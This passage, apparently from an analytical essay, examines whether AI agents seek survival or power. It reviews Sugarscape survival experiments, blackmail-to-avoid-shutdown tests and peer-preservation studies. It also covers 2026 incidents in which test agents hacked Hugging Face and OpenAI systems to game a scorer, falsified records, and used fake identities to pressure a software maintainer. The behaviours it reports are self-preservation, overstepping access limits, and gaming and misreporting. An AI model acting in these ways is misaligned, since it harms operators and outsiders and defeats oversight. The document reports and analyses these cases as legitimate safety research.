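Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in a simulated world where they had to compete with one another. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Each agent used energy with every step and died when it ran out. It could collect more from certain cells, and in some versions it could also reproduce, give energy to others, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and did not tell them to survive.

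The models gathered energy even when they were alone. Over 200 steps, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 units, although moving at every step would have used only 400. So a model without rivals can still accumulate far more than it needs. But we can infer little from this about what it wanted, because the prompt described energy and the fact that agents die without it, and gave the model little else to do. In a later version with many agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring.

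Masumori and Ikegami tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy and no way to get more except from the other. They repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
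| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before one attack, an agent sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The attackers killed their victims for their energy, which is competition as Hobbes described it. They had no grudge against their victims and didn't try to rule them. But five of the eight models never attacked, so scarcity and a rival were not enough to produce violence.

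It is harder to say what the extra energy was for. With nothing left to gather, killing the other agent would only have postponed death. Means-end reasoning requires a goal, and the researchers had given the agents no task beyond living in the simulation. The models may have taken survival as their goal because the prompt made it look like the point of the exercise.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their results to imitation. They argue that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models learn this reasoning when they learn to predict the text. The prompt may also have encouraged the agents to write as living creatures, because it told them who their parents and descendants were and who had attacked them, and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings.

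The effect of the "game" sentence supports the same conclusion, since it changed what some models did without changing what they stood to gain. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a game because its aggression had been a survival instinct and not a strategy for winning. But a model playing a desperate survivor in one story and a harmless player in another would produce the same pattern. The number of trials also seems very small. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

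In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a zone of deadly poison. GPT-4o set out for the treasure every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always entered the poison. In those three models, any drive to survive was weaker than the drive to complete the task.

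The refusals don't show that the other models valued survival for its own sake. According to the prompt, an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon, and the models that always went in got only about half as far as on the safe path, presumably because they died. An agent that wanted only the treasure might therefore also turn back. A version in which an agent could certainly deliver the treasure before dying would separate the two motives.

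### Blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which models faced a threat from particular people. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies used blackmail 65% to 96% of the time when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals.

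Blackmail is a clear case of power over someone, and here the model wanted that power only to make the supervisor call off the shutdown. Benjamin Wright, a co-author of the study, told VentureBeat that such a system harms the company it works for either to protect itself or to "accomplish what it thinks it should do", and either reason could explain why the model wanted to stay on. Some models blackmailed even when replacement was the only threat and the company's goals had not changed. That makes it less likely that they acted only to protect an assigned goal, though a model might also believe that it would do the job better than its replacement.

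The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a deadline, a villain and a secret that readers would expect to be used for blackmail. A model that was good at continuing stories might choose blackmail for that reason, without caring about its survival or its task.

Google DeepMind research from March 2026 suggests that blackmail and similar behaviour in earlier tests came largely from prompts stressing how important it was for the model to achieve its goal (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without this emphasis, the risk fell to almost nothing. The researchers also noted that companies almost never use such language in practice.

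We would expect the DeepMind result from means-end reasoning, just as the coffee robot is more likely to press the button when the coffee is worth more. But telling a character that nothing matters except the mission also sets up a certain kind of story, so the result doesn't rule out imitation. It does count against the idea that models bring a strong desire for survival or power to every situation, because such a desire would not depend on a reminder about the goal.

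Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored 0% on the same test. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* described the training behind this change. One method used examples of an AI system behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test. Another used conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The second method achieved the same improvement with 1/28 as much data, even though its examples were much less like the test.

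This finding matters for LeCun's view because it shows that developers can remove at least one kind of power-seeking with little data. Anthropic had considered whether badly designed rewards taught the models this behaviour, but concluded that it came mainly from the original training on text and that later training had failed to suppress it. The success of the advice conversations is consistent with this, since a model learns from them what a decent character would think without ever being in danger itself. But the conversations could also work on a model that reasons from means to ends, by making it care more about the people in its way. That would be like raising *w*, the value the coffee robot places on not interfering.

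A score of 0% on a familiar test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. It found that the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but that it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. In a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which covered a wider range of simulated jobs, some agents misbehaved in other ways, such as altering records or hiding a code change. These are forms of deception, and an agent can deceive people without seeking power.

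### Models that protect other models

In the experiments on maths problems, other agents mattered only because they could stop the model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested what happens when a model has a relationship with another model. According to Kahn, researchers led by Dawn Song at Berkeley invented an AI company and asked one model to evaluate another or to manage the files that contained it. If the first model did its job faithfully, the other would be shut down. The instructions didn't mention protecting anyone. The model learned only from documents that the other model existed and how the two had worked together.

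All the models tested sometimes protected another model by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown or copying its files to a different machine. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's files in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task, calling it unethical and arguing that the other model deserved a chance to appeal.

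A model that disables another model's shutdown takes a decision away from the people in charge, so it gains a form of power over them. It doesn't do this to complete its task, because the task would have led to the shutdown, and it doesn't gain any rank. If the model has a goal here, it is to keep the other model in existence, and power over the operators is a means to that goal. Neither LeCun's drive to dominate nor Russell's single-minded robot describes this case very well. Loyalty can also give an agent a reason to take control, and LeCun's argument about dominance doesn't rule this out.

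Knowing of another model also made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of another model and in 1% when it didn't. Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested this directly by asking four models to decide on their own shutdown with and without information about another model. With that information, the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. At least one of the four models complied fully with the shutdown decisions.

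These results are the best evidence from language models that the presence of others matters, but they don't support the claim about circumstances in the way Hobbes would have expected. The other model wasn't competing for anything and posed no threat, so rivalry can't explain the increase. Neither can the usefulness of survival for the assigned task. In some trials Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that if it were shut down, the other model would "lose its partner". We shouldn't rely heavily on such statements, because a model's written reasoning may fit the story without causing its behavior.

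Imitation is a plausible explanation, since human writing is full of examples of people protecting their friends and sometimes strangers. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that models might have learned this pattern from human data, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Training models to avoid harming people could produce such an aversion if the models generalized too broadly. Song told Kahn that her team didn't yet know the cause.

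The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Their prompts contained none of the language about important goals that the DeepMind team had blamed for earlier results. Models also protected other models that had been uncooperative, though less often, so earlier cooperation wasn't the only reason for the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied another model's files even when the researchers ran the test in software that companies use to build real agents, though the company and the shutdown in the scenario were still fictional.

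Two further comparisons would help identify the motive. In one, the model's task would destroy something valuable that isn't an agent, such as the only copy of a large database. If models protected the database just as often, they might dislike irreversible losses. In the other, an honest evaluation would get a human employee fired. Song said her team had not yet studied this case. If models also falsified reviews to save human colleagues, a broad aversion to harm would explain their behavior better than a special loyalty to other machines.

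## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

Researchers who test language models usually invent the companies, the emails and the threats. In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability also went beyond their permitted scope on real computer systems. Nobody had designed these tests to tempt the agents into seeking power, so it is somewhat less likely that the models were just playing a part in a familiar story. But investigators had to infer the agents' motives afterwards from what they did and wrote.

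### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents without its usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

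No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of those were probably impossible. On 8 July, an agent that could not find a way to solve its task left a request for help in a software store that many agents shared. Other agents replied, and the store became a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

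Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive it. Some thought Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, might hold records of other test runs showing how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

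### What the agents gained and why they wanted it

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, got administrator access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of the shared software store inside OpenAI. On 19 July, other agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

This was almost entirely power to do things. The agents made little attempt to influence anyone at either company. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first accepted the veto.

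OpenAI and METR describe the agents' purpose slightly differently. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR used AI agents to read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time, and to label each of their reasons:

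| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's staff didn't have time to check these labels in detail. But a solution and knowledge of the scorer would both help an agent to pass, so it matters little for motive whose description is better. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are more interesting, because both are useful for many purposes, as Omohundro and Bostrom said resources would be. One of the main coordinators of the attack had no definite plan for what it might find. It wrote that the logs of earlier attempts might contain something new, and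 that it had a large budget left.

OpenAI also found an agent that had gained power during training. Its task was to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched the machine, gave itself full administrator control and changed the time stamp, and the training process rewarded it. The goal was modest, and no rival or ally was involved. This case is better evidence than the Hugging Face attack that a real system can seek power to do things for reasons unrelated to other agents.

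### Partners, recruits and test subjects

Most agents on the message board treated the others as partners. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a leading organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

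By Dahl's definition, the organiser had power over the agents that carried out its assignments if they would not otherwise have done that work. But it showed little sign of caring about rank. It wrote, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". In another case, an agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate hesitated, announced a countdown in case anyone objected, and then took over. When the first agent came back, it thanked the teammate. An animal defending its rank would probably have treated the takeover as a challenge.

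Some agents also used their partners as test subjects. Some experiments were likely to end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, so the organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly among agents running out of budget. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the results would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that "continuity and fairness says go", and apparently went ahead. The agent pressing it wanted power over it for the sake of a shared project.

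Like the hide-and-seek teams, these agents had a social history. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this led them to improvise their own channels. During training, some agents found notes left by others and began to cooperate, and rewards reinforced this. This history may help explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its history seems to have made it willing to follow other agents, but that isn't the same as a desire for power over them.

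### Whether they wanted control for its own sake

The agents' persistence is the best reason to suspect that some of them did. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until the company noticed on 19 July. METR was not sure whether or how they had used their administrator credentials for the software store. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned no money, held no funds and bought no computing capacity. They used machines that nobody had given them, but did nothing to become financially independent of the people who paid for those machines.

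Agents also gave up opportunities for control that no longer seemed useful. The organiser had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to ExploitGym's. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent found no connection, though its run also ended soon afterwards. Another agent set up an experiment to learn more about the scorer, then deleted the experiment after deciding that it put the agent's own task at risk.

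Some agents agreed to end their own runs. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already lost its chance of passing, so continuing would do little for its task. An agent with a strong final desire to survive or keep its power would have had a reason to refuse.

Training may also have turned a useful means into a habit. OpenAI found that its agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one of the research model's training runs went on, and that doing so sometimes earned them reward. If Carlsmith is right that training can produce a desire for power in this way, an agent might come to want access rather than rank, and collect credentials whenever it found some without working out what they were for.

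An Anthropic experiment makes this explanation more plausible. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, and it became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later in July, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to influence a person. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given its agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to measure what they could do. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of these runs, as Infosecurity Magazine's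 *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. We can't tell from these figures which model is more likely to misbehave unless we also know how many runs each one made.

In one case, agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where a maintainer decides which changes to accept. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that the agents created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. None of the agents' attempts succeeded, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) knew of no real harm, but the agents were clearly seeking power over a person.

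The agents' purpose seems to have been to complete the challenge, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports. They treated the maintainer as an obstacle and used invented people as tools. METR cites AISI's report as another case in which agents improvised message boards, so the agents here may also have treated one another as partners. To show that they wanted control for its own sake, we would need evidence that they kept applying pressure once the maintainer's approval no longer mattered to the challenge.

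In the Hugging Face case, even a polite email to a stranger was vetoed, while AISI's agents invented people to pressure a stranger. Agents that are willing to break into computers may therefore differ a good deal in how they are willing to treat people, and restraint in one incident is poor evidence of restraint in another.

### Failures of task scope

Perhaps these agents were not seeking power in any interesting sense, and their instructions did not set proper limits. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI listed five factors that might have contributed. One was that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. The models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its products.

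Unclear instructions do not fully explain this behaviour, though. Nobody told AISI's agents what was forbidden in any of the 122 runs, yet they stayed within bounds in 112 of them. At OpenAI, the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). That may be true of its aim, but METR later found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

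So LeCun was wrong to say that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked. It would have been closer to the truth to say that they were doing what the scoring rewarded. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined OpenAI's grading system. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent that couldn't answer received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating.

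Suppose a pass scores 1 and any failure scores 0. An agent with an impossible task gets 0 if it admits defeat, so even a 1% chance of cheating successfully makes the attempt worthwhile. If getting caught scored −1, cheating would have a better expected score than admitting defeat only if it worked more than half the time. Knox thought the lack of a penalty for getting caught was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

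A failure of scope explains why the agents' limits didn't hold, but not why they used their freedom to gather access and credentials. Instrumental convergence could explain that, since access and credentials were likely to help with the task. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits Russell's concern about machines that pursue the wrong objective.

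### How far we can infer motives from incidents

METR's evidence about motives comes mainly from the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% did so in small tests. They didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning to impress the scorer, but the reasoning may still not be what drove their behaviour.

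The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The model's analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and METR warned that the examples it chose might be too charitable. This is a particular reason for caution about the agents' apparent altruism.

There was also no comparison group. The closest substitute is OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. An agent that always wanted more power would have had a reason to seek it on easy tasks too, so the difference suggests that agents looked for other means mostly when they were stuck. But an agent stops working once it solves its task, so it has less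 time to discover a message board.

A better comparison would be to rerun the same agents with solvable tasks, without the message board, or with an opportunity to gain access that couldn't help them. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that investigators should find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had caused its behaviour. Both questions were outside this investigation's scope.

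Known incidents are also not a random sample. Financiarul, citing Fortune, reports more than 100 incidents of this kind. In November 2026, SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* relayed an NBC News report on California's civil complaint against OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these cases public. Even a complete list of detected incidents would leave out agents that gained access without anyone noticing and agents that had the opportunity but ignored it. We would need to count both to know how often agents seek power.
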